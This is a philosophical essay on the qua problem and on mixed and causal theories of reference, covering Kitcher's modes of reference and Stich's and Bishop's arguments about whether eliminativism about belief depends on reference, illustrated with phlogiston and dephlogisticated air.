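Naming a kind from a sample still requires a description, because any sample belongs to many kinds. The sample in Priestley's vessel was oxygen, but it was also an element, a gas and something that supports burning. If he had pointed to it and said "I name that kind of thing", that would not have settled which kind he had named. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin word for "as". In their example, the person who introduced the word "echidna" was looking at an animal that was also a monotreme (an egg-laying mammal), a mammal and a vertebrate, so we need to explain why the word applies only to echidnas.

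On a *mixed theory*, a causal link and a true description fix the reference together. Someone who points at a tiger and names "that animal species" rules out mammals in general and the tiger's stripes as referents. The theory also explains how reference can fail: a term refers to nothing if the description is false of whatever the speaker was in contact with. But this requirement weakens Kripke's verdict about the cats. If people had named cats as an animal species, and they turned out to be demons, there were no cats. *The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* (2023) recounts how "causal descriptivists" relied further on description by building the causal-historical theory into their analysis of names and natural kind terms. "Jonah" could then mean something like "the person at the start of the chain from which I got this name".

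P. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher proposed a more exact mixed theory in 2000. Speakers associate a kind term with several properties of its samples, and conjecture that the total causes of those properties have some underlying property in common. The *total cause* of a property includes everything that contributes to it. For example, water boils at 100°C at sea level, dissolves salt and is transparent. Air pressure helps to determine the boiling point but not the transparency, and the structure of salt helps to explain why it dissolves but not why water boils when it does. The structure of the water molecule contributes to all three. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the sets of factors that make up the three total causes, that structure is in

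T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ T₃,

while air pressure and the structure of salt are not. "Water" then refers to whatever has that structure.

This theory does not automatically give the usual verdict that "phlogiston" refers to nothing. Charcoal and many metals burn, give off heat and light, and can turn a calx into a metal. Their reducing power, which is their readiness to give up electrons, contributes to all of these properties. So if "phlogiston" came with only this list and a conjecture that these properties have a common inner cause, it would refer to reducing power. It would refer to nothing only if its description also required something that reducing power lacks, such as being a material that passes into the air.

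Other mixed theorists built more into the description. Berent Enç argued in 1976 that the reference of a theoretical term depends partly on the properties that are supposed to make its object the kind of thing it is, and Frederick Kroon defended another mixed account in 1985. Stathis Psillos (1999) held that a theoretical term comes with a core description of how its object produces the effects scientists want to explain. He concluded that "phlogiston" refers to nothing, because nothing in nature fits its core description. His conclusion is plausible if the core includes the release of a substance. But someone must decide what belongs in the core, and Crum Brown would have left the substance out. Lewis faced the same difficulty when he considered whether some platitudes about the mind are indispensable.

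Reinikainen rejects the demand for a description, asking how the words in the first descriptions got their reference if every grounding requires a true description. He adds that children learn "dog" before "animal", which suggests that they do not need the wider category to name the narrower one. On his account, a speaker who points at a cat names the property that explains most of the cat's other properties. The cat's genetic material and evolutionary history explain its whiskers, its hunting and why it is a mammal, but being a mammal does not explain all of its typical features.

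He claims this only for some terms, mainly those for large, observable kinds such as cats, gold and water, and says it does not generally work for highly theoretical terms such as "electron". His view could help with a gas in a vessel, since the molecular structure of oxygen explains how the gas behaves. It helps less with "phlogiston" or "belief", because nobody could observe their supposed objects in the same way.

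Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, respond to the qua problem by giving later theorists a role in fixing reference. If such a view applies to "phlogiston", the chemists who abandoned the word may have helped to make it empty, rather than simply discovering that it had always been so. If they had followed Crum Brown, the word might have referred to potential energy all along.

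### Kitcher's three modes of reference

In 1978, Kitcher questioned whether a term such as "dephlogisticated air" must have a single referent. He developed his answer in *The Advancement of Science* (1993), where he distinguishes an expression *type*, such as the word "star", from its *tokens*, the particular occasions on which someone says or writes it. In his view, different tokens of one type can refer in different ways. Bishop and Stich quote his description of three modes of reference.

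- In the *descriptive* mode, the speaker's main intention is to pick out whatever fits a certain description. The token refers to whatever fits it, if anything does.
- In the *baptismal* mode, the speaker's main intention is to pick out a particular thing that is present, or a set of things of which one is present.
- In the *conformist* mode, the speaker intends to use the word as other people do, or as she did earlier. The reference then depends on a causal chain that leads back to a descriptive or baptismal first use.

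Priestley sometimes used "dephlogisticated air" for what remains when one removes from air the substance that burning bodies emit. Those uses referred to nothing, since burning bodies emit no such substance. On other occasions he mainly intended to talk about the gas that he and some mice had breathed in an experiment, and the phrase then referred to oxygen. Kitcher concludes that when Priestley used the phrase in this second way to say that dephlogisticated air supports combustion better than ordinary air, he was stating a truth about oxygen. Bishop and Stich accept the example but dispute the step from the phrase's reference to the statement's truth.

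Kitcher wanted this result to defend scientific realism, the view that successful, mature scientific theories are at least approximately true. Larry Laudan had listed once-successful theories, including phlogiston theory, whose central terms he thought referred to nothing. Kitcher replied that supporters of these theories had often referred to real things and discovered truths about them, which they stated in "flawed language".

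The way chemists wrote to each other gives his account some support. *Reference natural kinds and elements* describes late-eighteenth-century chemists who used several names for the same gas interchangeably when discussing the work of someone with a different theory. "Dephlogisticated air" translated almost exactly into other names for oxygen, even though "dephlogisticated" had no counterpart in the language of Lavoisier's followers. This would be hard to explain if every use of the phrase depended on the description it contains.

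It is harder to say which mode a given token has. Priestley thought the gas in his vessel was air without phlogiston, so he usually had no reason to choose between referring to that gas and referring to whatever fit the description. Suppose he had written, "Dephlogisticated air is air that has lost its phlogiston, and a mouse lives longer in it." The opening words suggest the descriptive mode, in which the phrase refers to nothing. But then "it" also refers to nothing, and he has said nothing true about the mouse. If the mode is baptismal, he has said something true about the mouse but something false about oxygen. Kitcher's theory gives an answer only if one of Priestley's intentions was dominant, and there may be nothing in his letters, or even in his mind, that made either one dominant.

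The same method would divide the uses of "phlogiston" and "belief". When Cavendish called the gas in a jar "phlogiston", he may have been referring to hydrogen, although most uses of the word would still refer to nothing. Someone who attends to her own state of mind and calls it "this belief" may refer to that state, while a theorist who uses "belief" for a separate state of memory may refer to nothing. Kitcher's account would then give no single answer to whether "belief" has been eliminated.

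One theory of reference may also not suit every case. According to *Meta-Incommensurability between Theories of Meaning*, we may need incompatible theories of reference to understand how different chemical theories describe the world. The table shows how much the verdicts differ. The mixed theorists and Kitcher developed their accounts for scientific terms, so the "belief" entries in their rows extend their views to folk psychology.

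| Theory of reference | "Phlogiston" | "Dephlogisticated air" | "Belief" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description theory | Nothing | Nothing, if the loss of phlogiston is essential; otherwise oxygen | Nothing, if folk psychology is false enough; otherwise the state that fits it best |
| Purely causal theory | Hydrogen or reducing power, depending on what chemists attached the word to | Oxygen | An inner state of some kind, even if folk psychology is badly wrong |
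| Mixed theory | Nothing, if it had to be a substance that fire releases; otherwise perhaps reducing power | Oxygen, if the description is "the gas in which things burn best"; nothing, if it is "air without phlogiston" | An inner state, if one fits the description that goes with the word; otherwise nothing |
| Kitcher's theory | Usually nothing; perhaps hydrogen in some uses | Oxygen in some uses, nothing in others | Perhaps an inner state in some uses and nothing in others |

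## Stich's argument that there may be no fact about elimination

Choosing among these theories of reference requires knowing what would make one of them correct. Starting from this question, Stich argued in 1991 that none of them is correct for the terms of a badly mistaken theory. In the same paper, he argued separately that eliminativism would be uninteresting even if it were true.

### From unclear intuitions to no fact

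Philosophers mostly test theories of reference against intuitions about cases such as Jonah's. Stich asks why anyone's intuition about Jonah should count as evidence. He thinks the most plausible answer is that people have an unstated theory of what words refer to, which he calls *folk semantics*. It guides their judgements about such cases much as an unstated grammar guides their judgements about sentences. On this view, a philosopher's theory of reference is a psychological theory, and it is correct if it describes folk semantics accurately or at least assigns the same referents to words.

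1. A theory of reference is correct only if its answers match those of folk semantics.
2. If a theory is seriously mistaken, folk semantics generally gives no answer about whether its terms refer to anything.
3. So if folk psychology is seriously mistaken, there is no answer to whether "believes that it is raining", or any similar predicate, refers to anything.
4. Eliminativists claim that such predicates refer to nothing.
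5. Therefore, if folk psychology is seriously mistaken, eliminativism is neither true nor false.

Eliminativists' evidence that there are no beliefs is that folk psychology is seriously mistaken. If they can't show that it is, they have no case, but if they can, then on Stich's argument their thesis has no truth value.

Stich's general reason for the second step is that people develop folk theories for everyday purposes. Hardly anyone needs to know in daily life what the terms of a discredited science refer to, so there is little reason to expect folk semantics to cover them. He also gives a way to check this. The reader picks a theory they think is largely correct and one of its central terms, then imagines scientists rejecting the theory's claims one at a time and replacing each with something very different. After each change, the reader asks whether the term, as people used it in the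 old theory, referred to anything.

In an invented example, biologists make four discoveries about viruses.

- Viruses carry no genes of their own.
- They do not pass from one person to another, because each patient's own cells produce them.
- They do not cause measles or flu, but appear only once the illness has begun.
- They are not even particles in the body. The shapes under the microscope come from the way technicians prepare the samples.

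After the first discovery, most people would probably say that viruses exist and that biologists had misdescribed them. After the second or third, many would hesitate. Stich reports that most people who try the exercise often lose any clear intuition once they imagine that the theory is seriously mistaken. But he calls his second step an empirical claim, and admits that a persuasive defence would need more data than he had.

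The example also suggests that clear intuitions can return. After the fourth discovery, most people would probably say that there had never been any viruses. Stich introduces eliminativism by comparing beliefs with witches, phlogiston and caloric, which he treats as nonexistent. The theories of all three were seriously mistaken. If folk semantics gave no answer for any such theory, "There is no phlogiston" would have no truth value either. Stich says only that such questions *generally* have no answer, so there may be exceptions, and an eliminativist can hope that belief is one of them. The argument would show that eliminativism might lack a truth value. It would lack one if folk psychology is wrong enough to make people unsure whether beliefs exist, but not if it is so wrong that people are sure they don't.

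### A pilot study of Democritus and Mendel

Stich describes a small pilot study in *Deconstructing the Mind* (quoted in Cohnitz 2007, *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?*). He told people what Democritus had said about atoms, or what Mendel had said about genes, and then what modern scientists say. He asked them to assume that the modern account is correct and to judge whether Democritus or Mendel was referring to the same things. He also invented similar cases. After a preliminary analysis of about a hundred responses, he found little agreement and dropped the project. He concluded that there are probably no systematic, widely shared principles behind such judgements.

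This result differs from the one his 1991 argument needs, which is that the question of what a term refers to has no answer at all. Suppose Anna is sure that Democritus was referring to atoms and Ben is sure that he wasn't. Each may have a folk semantics that gives a definite answer, in which case the question could have one answer for Anna and another for Ben. Later surveys of intuitions about reference raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

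Stich also asked whether Democritus referred to the same things as modern scientists, which is a different question from whether he referred to anything. Someone could answer "no" because she thinks his word referred to nothing or that it referred to something else. Scientists have kept both "atom" and "gene", so the reported examples do not show how people judge a term that scientists dropped, such as "phlogiston".

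The disagreement is a bigger problem for the first step. If people share no principles about reference, there is no single folk semantics for a theory of reference to match. Stich already doubted in 1991 that our judgements about reference rest on a stable, unstated theory. He set the doubt aside because it led to general scepticism about reference, and he wanted an argument that did not depend on that scepticism.

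Stich's next paper, *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?*, contains a possible explanation of why the intuitions are so unsteady. He describes work by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and others on how people sort things into categories. Rosch proposed that people compare a thing with a *prototype*, an idealised description of a typical member of the category, instead of checking it against a definition. For example, the prototype of a bird may include flying and singing, but people still count an emu as a bird because it has enough of the other features. Other psychologists think people sometimes construct a concept on the spot to suit the situation.

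Stich uses this research to question philosophers' definitions of mental representation, and thinks much of what he says applies to reference too. If it does, a typical case of reference would be something like "cat", which is causally linked to cats and associated with mostly true beliefs about them. "Phlogiston" is causally linked to real things, but the beliefs associated with it are mostly false. A person's judgment of how similar it is to the typical case may depend on which of these two features she has in mind when asked, so her answers may vary.

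### When a missing answer means a missing fact

There may be a fact about what a term refers to even if folk semantics gives no answer. Stich explains in his replies to critics that *Deconstructing the Mind* took up this possibility by comparing folk semantics with two other unstated theories.

Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky hold that a sentence is grammatical in a dialect if and only if the grammar in the minds of the dialect's speakers classifies it as grammatical. On this view, a linguist can describe that grammar wrongly, but the grammar itself can't be wrong, because nothing else determines which sentences are grammatical. If reference works the same way, a word refers to a thing if and only if folk semantics implies that it does. Where folk semantics leaves open whether a word refers to something, there is then no fact about whether it does.

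The other comparison is with *folk physics*, the unstated theory that people rely on when they throw a ball or carry a cup. The psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues found that many people's folk physics is closer to the medieval theory of impetus than to Newton's laws, so it is wrong about how objects move. It also leaves some questions about nature unanswered. For example, it gives no answer about whether a metal conducts electricity without resistance near absolute zero, but physicists discovered that some metals do. If folk semantics is like folk physics, people's hesitation about badly mistaken theories proves nothing, and we should expect to learn what "belief" refers to from some science of language.

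The first step of the indeterminacy argument therefore depends on the comparison with grammar. Devitt asks why we should treat ordinary people as authorities on semantics but not on physics, biology or economics. He calls the comparison a neat suggestion, but elsewhere he denies that speakers mentally represent a grammar. Stich answers that even if Devitt is right about grammar, something must guide people's intuitions about reference, and an unstated theory is a good candidate.

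Stich also defends the idea that rules in someone's head could create the facts they describe. He imagines inventing "Stich-chess", a variant of chess with the extra rule that a player is checkmated if a capture leaves him with only three pieces. Because he invented the game, Stich can know without further inquiry that such a capture is checkmate. One could extend his example to a case the rules leave open. Chess players often don't count pawns as pieces. If the extra rule does not settle whether pawns count, there is no fact about whether a player with three pieces and two pawns has lost, and the inventor is free to add a rule either way.

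Reference, unlike the motion of a ball, depends on speakers, but it doesn't follow that it depends on their *theory* of reference. The price of bread depends on people buying and selling it, and there is a fact about what bread costs even though most of them have no correct theory of how prices form. Similarly, on a causal-historical theory, speakers make "Jonah" refer to a certain man by passing the name along, whatever they would say if asked what makes a name refer. Stich has shown how there could be no fact that settles an unanswered question about reference, but he hasn't shown that reference is more like checkmate than like the price of bread.

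### REFERENCE and its many rivals

For his other argument, Stich assumes that folk semantics does give an answer and that it is the one eliminativists want. He also assumes that some causal-historical theory describes folk semantics best. Such a theory has to state which ways of introducing a word fix its reference, and which ways of passing the word on preserve that reference. If the aim is to describe folk semantics, these are the ways that people intuitively accept.

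Stich thinks that these chains vary in kind. The chain that links his use of "Rebecca" to his daughter is notably different from the one that links "water" to water, and both differ from the one that links "quark" to quarks. He does not spell out the differences, but some are easy to see. Being like his daughter is not enough to make "Rebecca" apply to someone else, whereas "water" applies to everything with the same nature as the first samples, so its chain has to include that relation of sameness. The chain for "quark" includes a piece of theory, because nobody could point to a quark when the physicist Murray Gell-Mann introduced the word in 1964 for particles that he used to explain the properties of protons, neutrons and related particles. According to Stich, these chains share no substantive property that makes them all cases of reference, and they belong together only because common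 sense counts them all as such.

If so, one could group chains in many other ways, each of which would give a different relation between words and things. Stich calls these alternatives REFERENCE\*, REFERENCE\*\* and so on. Some differ from ordinary reference in only a few cases, others in many. The table gives an invented example, in which eliminativists are right that "believes that it is raining" refers to nobody.

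| Expression | Refers to | REFERS\* to | REFERS\*\* to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rebecca" | Stich's daughter | Stich's daughter | Stich's daughter |
| "Jonah" | The man the tales were about | The man who was in the fish | The man the tales were about |
| "believes that it is raining" | Nobody | Nobody | Everyone who is disposed to act as if it is raining |

The predicate has an empty extension under reference but not under REFERENCE\*\*. Stich asks why we should care more about the first fact than the second, if the only difference is that ordinary reference happens to be embedded in our folk semantics. He thinks finding out how the mind works is important, and learning how much of folk psychology is false is of some interest. But he calls the further question of whether its terms really refer "at best a quixotic enterprise".

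### Is ordinary reference special?

One might reply that reference matters because truth depends on it, and people need true beliefs to get what they want. Suppose Mary is thirsty and accepts the sentence "There is water in the well". Because "water" refers to water, the sentence is true if there is water in the well, and its truth helps explain why she gets a drink when she goes there. On a different relation that links "water" to sand, the sentence is "TRUE\*" if there is sand in the well, which does not explain why Mary gets a drink. So some relations between words and things explain successful action better than others, whatever our intuitions favour.

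This is a good reply to the more extravagant alternatives, but it doesn't single out ordinary reference. A relation that differs from ordinary reference only over "Jonah" explains Mary's success just as well. The relations at issue in the dispute about eliminativism are similarly close. They link "water" and "well" to the same things, but differ over the terms of a mistaken theory.

One could try to use successful action to choose among the close alternatives too. People successfully predict that Granny will go to the fridge because she believes there is beer in it. If "believes that there is beer in the fridge" picks out people in some real state, many such statements are true, which would help explain why the predictions work. By this standard, "belief" should refer to something. But the phlogiston chemists also correctly predicted that heating a calx with charcoal would restore the metal,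 so the same standard would make "phlogiston" refer to reducing power, or whatever else made their predictions come out right. Anyone who wants "phlogiston" to be empty therefore needs a further reason for preferring one relation to another.

Stich is unlikely to accept that truth has a special value anyway. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, he thinks people should choose the ways of reasoning that best achieve what they value for its own sake, and suspects that few value truth in that way. Michael Bishop replied that people cannot help favouring reliable ways of forming beliefs, so even by Stich's own standard they have a reason to use them. Stich disagreed, saying he could knowingly choose a less reliable way of reasoning. Even if Bishop is right, his argument favours ordinary reference only over relations that would make our methods of forming beliefs less reliable. It would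 not help decide whether a term from a discarded theory refers.

Another objection is that adopting an alternative relation changes what our words pick out without changing the world. If people used "unicorn" for rhinoceroses, they could truthfully say "There are unicorns", but a child who had hoped to ride a horse with a horn would be just as disappointed. Similarly, if nobody has the inner states that folk psychology describes, that is a striking discovery about people, even if "belief" REFERS\*\* to many states that they do have.

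Stich could agree with most of this, since he also thinks the psychological discovery is important. But he thinks any question that remains once the psychology is complete is uninteresting. If we know which states people have and which folk-psychological claims are false, then learning that "belief" is empty may only tell us something about the word. This is plausible if a pattern in the brain fits three of the five claims that Anna and Ben weighed. It is much less plausible if nothing fits any of them, because then "There are no beliefs" is a natural way to report what the psychologists found.

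### What if the sciences need several kinds of reference?

In 1991, Stich argued that folk semantics gives too few answers, and a year later he worried that there may be too many. *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* distinguishes the study of how people conceive of something from the study of what it is. An anthropologist can describe what people in a society think disease is, but anyone who wants to know what disease is should study biology or medicine. We might likewise ignore folk semantics and ask what relation between words and things scientists need for their explanations. In *Deconstructing the Mind*, Stich called this the *proto-science* project.

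The difficulty, Stich suggested in 1996, is that linguists, anthropologists, evolutionary biologists and historians of science might each need a different notion of reference, and some might need more than one. He takes the idea from Robert Cummins, a philosopher who argued that it is naive to expect every branch of cognitive science to use the same notion of mental representation. For example, a historian explaining why Priestley's experiments worked might use a notion of reference that links "dephlogisticated air" to the gas in his vessel. A historian explaining why Priestley drew the wrong conclusions might need one that links the phrase to the description he had in mind, which fits nothing.

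If there are several correct accounts of reference, eliminativism has to specify which one it uses. It will probably be true on some accounts and false on others, and without a specified account it has no definite truth conditions. Stich also thought that this would make eliminativism less alarming. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had written that the collapse of common-sense psychology would be the greatest intellectual catastrophe in human history. Stich replied that nobody would claim that eliminativism would be such a catastrophe on *every* theory of reference. Someone might still show that it would be one on a particular theory, but he had no idea how the argument would go.

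Stich's premise about the sciences was mostly a conjecture. In 1996 he also doubted that any of them made real explanatory use of a relation like reference. Devitt pointed to linguists who explain the meaning of a sentence by the conditions under which it is true, and who seem to need reference to do so. Stich later withdrew his brusque dismissal, but he was not convinced that these linguists need more than a deflationary notion, on which the disquotation principle ("something is an F if and only if 'F' refers to it") is all there is to know about reference.

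Devitt thought that a theorist could find the right relation without first surveying the sciences. In his view, she should start with clear examples, such as "cat" and cats, and clear non-examples, such as "cat" and dogs, look for what the examples have in common, and then check whether the relation she has found is useful in science. Stich objected that ordinary examples will not separate the rival theories, because "cat" has both a causal link to cats and a description that fits them. Examples such as Jonah's would separate the theories, but surveys suggest that people disagree about these.

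Stich raises a more telling objection by supposing that the theorist succeeds and finds two reference relations. Devitt thought that "bachelor" and "vixen" probably refer by description, while many other words refer through causal chains. The chemists' word "phlogiston" has causal links to real substances, as words that refer through causal chains do, but it also comes with a description of the kind that fixes the reference of other words. It refers to something if it refers through the causal links, and to nothing if it refers by description. The theorist already knows about both the links and the description, so no further test of the word's history will show which kind of reference it has. The discovery that "jade" covers two minerals does not raise this problem, because when jewellers disagree about a stone, a mineralogist can test whether it is jadeite, nephrite or neither.

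This objection does not depend on folk semantics having gaps, and it avoids the doubt about whether gaps in our intuitions are gaps in the facts. Devitt could still find a third feature that decides which kind of reference a term has, such as the intention with which speakers introduced it. But Kitcher's account of Priestley already relied on such intentions, and it gave no definite answer when neither intention was dominant.

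### Venus, the big bang and black holes

All these arguments assume that what exists depends on what our words refer to, a premise that isn't specific to belief. Frank Jackson, an Australian philosopher, wrote that if the argument works for beliefs and desires, it also works for "the big bang, cures for AIDS, Venus, and so on". Stich says that Jackson had persuaded him of this years earlier. According to Cohnitz, Stich also credited John Searle and Christopher Gauker with persuading him that the idiosyncrasy argument must be wrong, because it would make every dispute about existence pointless.

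The idiosyncrasy argument applies to every term that refers. "Venus" and "black hole" refer by the same relation as "belief", so if that relation matters only because our intuitions happen to favour it, whether "black hole" refers to something is no more interesting than whether "belief" does. An astronomer who spent years looking for black holes would have been working on a trivial question. That conclusion is absurd, so at least one of the argument's premises must be false, though, as Cohnitz points out, the absurdity does not by itself show which one.

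The indeterminacy argument extends less easily. In its 1991 form it covers only the terms of seriously mistaken theories, and astronomers are not seriously mistaken about Venus. Even if there are several correct theories of reference, "Venus" may refer to a planet on all of them, and then "Venus exists" is true whichever one we use. The big bang is a less secure example, since cosmologists could still discover that they are wrong about much of it. But even for Venus there is a strange consequence. If its existence depends on what "Venus" refers to, then whether there is such a planet depends partly on which theory of reference is correct. Cohnitz describes a physicist who would have to wait for a theory of reference to learn whether black holes exist, and who might then get one answer from linguists and another from psychologists.

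Unlike Stich, Jackson kept the link between reference and existence. He accepted that if no theory of reference is the correct one, there is no correct answer about eliminativism. He concluded that some reference relation must be privileged when we ask what exists, even if scientists use many others for other purposes. According to a summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he proposed that the relations that matter are those we need to capture what we assert when we use sentences to express our thoughts.

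Stich replied that he could go through the whole eliminativist argument silently. If he only thinks that folk psychology is false, he still has to decide whether it follows that there are no beliefs. An account of how spoken words express thoughts will not help him, because he has said nothing. One could answer that he thinks in English, so an account of English words also covers his thoughts. But on Jackson's view, words get their reference from the thoughts people use them to express, so Jackson can't explain what thoughts refer to by appealing to words. He would need an account of how thoughts refer, and the same question about which relation is the right one would arise again.

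Stich instead gave up the link between reference and existence, though the sources disagree about when. *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* presents *Deconstructing the Mind* as arguing that there is no single correct account of reference, and hence no correct answer about whether eliminativism is true. That is a fair summary of an argument in the book's first chapter, but not of the chapter's conclusion. According to Cohnitz's page references, Stich describes the pilot study on pages 46 and 47, argues on page 50 that the non-existence of beliefs would be uninteresting, and reports the objection from Searle and Gauker on pages 51 and 52. He then rejects the step from a claim about reference to a claim about existence. In his later replies to critics, Stich also calls the no-fact view a conclusion he "once wanted to draw" and traces his reasons for abandoning it to the 1996 book. So he endorsed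 the no-fact conclusion in 1991 and had rejected the argument for it by 1996.

Stich could change his mind about this without retracting his claims about reference. Even if a theory of reference only describes our intuitions, and the relation it describes is an arbitrary choice from a large family, these are facts about words and the people who use them. There could still be a fact about whether beliefs exist, and it could still matter.

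## The missing step from reference to existence

Stich still accepts that beliefs exist if and only if "belief" refers to something, and in 1998 Bishop and Stich wrote that it is hard to think of a more obvious claim about reference. They object when philosophers describe some relation between words and things, such as a causal chain or the fit between a thing and a description, and then assume that the claim also holds for that relation.

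The claim about belief is an instance of the *disquotation principle*. For any predicate "F",

for every x, x is an F if and only if "F" refers to x.

With "pig" in place of "F", a thing is a pig if and only if "pig" refers to it. The word is in quotation marks on only one side, so the principle lets us infer a fact about animals from a fact about a word. If "unicorn" refers to nothing, it follows that there are no unicorns.

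Description theories, causal-historical theories and mixed theories are all *substantive* accounts of reference, meaning that each identifies reference with some relation R between words and things. An *argument from reference* about Fs has three stages.

1. She describes R and claims that it is reference.
2. She shows that "F" stands in R to something, or that it stands in R to nothing.
3. She uses the disquotation principle to conclude that there are Fs, or that there are none.

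The conclusion follows only if R itself satisfies the principle, so that

for every x, x is an F if and only if "F" stands in R to x.

Many relations between words and things do not satisfy the principle. Suppose R links "snow leopard" to every snow leopard that someone has photographed, and links other words to things in the same way. A snow leopard that no one has photographed is still a snow leopard, although "snow leopard" does not stand in R to it. R is obviously not reference, but a causal theorist has also picked out one relation among many, and Bishop and Stich ask for a reason to think that this one satisfies the principle.

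### Two arguments with the same gap

The eliminativist and Lycan can agree that folk psychology is a theory and that it is badly wrong, but they use different relations to reach opposite conclusions. The table sets out their arguments as Bishop and Stich reconstruct them.

| Stage | The eliminativist | Lycan |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a relation | The descriptive relation links a theoretical term to whatever has all or most of the properties the theory ascribes to its object | The causal relation links a theoretical term to the kind of thing at the other end of the right chain of uses |
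| Applying it to "belief" | Nothing has most of the properties that folk psychology ascribes to beliefs, so "belief" is linked to nothing | A certain kind of inner state that carries information is at the other end of the chain, so "belief" is linked to states of that kind |
| Drawing a conclusion about existence | There are no beliefs | States of that kind are beliefs, so there are beliefs |

Suppose Inspector Clouseau has an inner state that carries the information that the morning train is out of service. The state is at the other end of the causal chain, but it has few of the properties that folk psychology ascribes to beliefs. The state is a belief if the causal relation satisfies the disquotation principle, but not if the descriptive relation does, so the two relations cannot both satisfy it.

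The same reasoning applies to any two relations. If R₁ and R₂ both satisfy the principle for a word "F", then for every x,

"F" stands in R₁ to x ⇔ x is an F ⇔ "F" stands in R₂ to x.

So R₁ and R₂ link "F" to exactly the same things. If they differ over even one thing, at most one of them, and perhaps neither, satisfies the principle for that word. Besides mixed theories, Stich mentions Fred Dretske's account, based on the information a state carries, and Ruth Millikan's and David Papineau's accounts, based on biological function. If one of these is right, the eliminativist and Lycan may both have chosen the wrong relation.

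Two reference relations that differ over "belief" may still agree about "pig", and then both can satisfy the principle for "pig". But the eliminativist needs the principle to hold for "belief", where her relation and Lycan's disagree. Their success with ordinary words therefore does not show which of them, if either, justifies the last step, from reference to existence.

Bishop and Stich argue that treating the principle as true by definition would not remove the need for an argument. If no relation that violates the principle could count as reference, Lycan may not call his causal relation "reference" until he has shown that it satisfies the principle. If a relation could violate the principle and still be reference, he may call his relation "reference", but he may not use the principle to draw a conclusion about existence until he has shown that it holds of his relation. He needs the same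 argument in both cases, and so does the eliminativist. Bishop and Stich do not claim that such an argument is impossible, but they say that nobody has tried to give one and that they have no idea how one would begin.

### Why a deflationary account does not help

Some philosophers hold that there is no relation for a theory of reference to describe, and that it is a mistake to ask what reference consists in. According to these *deflationary* accounts, which Paul Horwich and Hartry Field have defended, the instances of the disquotation principle are all there is to know about reference in general. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "'Socrates' designates Socrates" as a typical instance for names.

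Deflationists still think "refers" is a useful word. Suppose a historian learns that Priestley listed ten substances in a notebook, now lost, and that the last of them never existed. She cannot name the substance, but she can say that the last word on the list referred to nothing. Horwich thinks "refers" exists only to meet this kind of logical need, by letting people talk about things indirectly, through the words for them.

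A deflationist doesn't have to show that her account satisfies the disquotation principle, because her account is the disquotation principle. But she cannot use it to find out whether there are beliefs. A causal theorist can trace the history of the word "belief" to try to discover whether it refers, without first deciding whether there are beliefs. The deflationist can establish that "belief" refers to an inner state only by establishing that the state is a belief, so, as Bishop and Stich point out, any argument from reference that she gave would be circular.

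By 2009, Stich was inclined to agree with Horwich and Field. This explains how he can accept every instance of the disquotation principle and still think that no theory of reference will show whether beliefs exist.

Bishop (2003), in *The pessimistic induction, the flight to reference and the metaphysical zoo*, suggests that "refers" has two senses. A word *o-refers* ("o" for "ontological") if and only if the things it names exist. It *s-refers* ("s" for "substantive") if and only if it stands in some substantive relation, such as a causal one, to something. In his example, a speaker believes that conscious beings called Gremlins are responsible for light. He points at an open window and asks someone to draw the shade because the Gremlins are hurting his eyes. To understand the request, we should take "Gremlins" to pick out the light, so the word s-refers. But it does not o-refer, since there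 are no Gremlins. Bishop argues that philosophers equivocate when they establish that a term s-refers and then conclude that its object exists.

A determined causal theorist could say that Gremlins do exist, that they are light, and that the speaker was wrong to think them conscious. Few people would accept this. If we reject it too, we can't use the relation that helps us understand the speaker's request to decide whether Gremlins exist. The example is useful because its relation, unlike the one that depends on photographs, is neither silly nor arbitrary, yet it still seems to violate the disquotation principle.

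### From reference to truth

Kitcher faces a similar difficulty in his defence of scientific realism. His reply to Laudan first distinguishes a theory's *working posits*, which scientists used to solve problems, from its *presuppositional posits*, which apparently had to exist if the theory was true but played little part in solving problems. In nineteenth-century physics, light waves were a working posit, while the ether, the medium in which they were supposed to travel, was a presuppositional posit, so Kitcher could give up the ether without much damage to realism. For the working posits, he relied on his account of reference, in which the same phrase can refer on one occasion and fail to refer on another.

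Bishop and Stich discuss Kitcher's argument about an occasion when Priestley mainly intended to talk about a gas he had just produced.

1. Priestley said, "Dephlogisticated air supports combustion better than ordinary air."
2. On that occasion, "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen.
3. Oxygen supports combustion better than ordinary air.
4. Therefore, what Priestley said was true.

The premises concern what Priestley said, what a phrase referred to and how oxygen behaves. None of them concerns when a statement is true, so Kitcher needs a further principle. The obvious candidate is that a statement of the form "a is F" is true if and only if "a" refers to something and "F" is true of that thing. Bishop and Stich find this as hard to deny as the disquotation principle. But Kitcher has to show that it holds for the complicated relation he calls reference, which depends on the speaker's dominant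 intention.

On a purely descriptive relation of reference, Priestley's phrase always refers to whatever fits the description "air without phlogiston". It then refers to nothing when he uses it for his gas, and his statement is not true. So if the principle about truth holds of Kitcher's relation, it does not hold of this one. Kitcher has given an account on which Priestley's statement would be true, but he has not shown that this account is the one that determines whether statements are true.

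Bishop and Stich discuss a defence that Kitcher suggested to them. Scientists often infer from observations that something exists, and then infer more about it. For example, Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently used the orbit of Uranus to calculate roughly where Neptune would be. Adams also inferred that it would look at least as bright as a ninth-magnitude star. When Galle found the planet, it looked like an eighth-magnitude star, which is slightly brighter. Similarly, Kitcher starts with how Priestley used a phrase, infers that it referred to oxygen, and then infers that what Priestley said was true.

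Bishop and Stich accept the astronomers' reasoning but deny that Kitcher's is like it. Adams and Le Verrier had extremely well-confirmed theories, including Newton's, to support each inference. Adams could not have just stipulated that the planet would be bright. Kitcher had no well-confirmed theory implying that the relation he described would make the right statements true. Bishop and Stich add that they would settle for much less than Newtonian physics, and that any cogent argument would do.

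### Does dephlogisticated air exist?

Bishop later argued that a realist like Kitcher would not want to fill the gap. If the disquotation principle holds for Kitcher's relation, then dephlogisticated air exists, since "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen. By the same reasoning, so do the light waves that were supposed to travel through the ether, and the realist has to admit a "metaphysical zoo" of objects from discarded theories. If the principle does not hold, the realist avoids admitting these objects, but his theory of reference no longer helps to show that the objects of successful theories exist.

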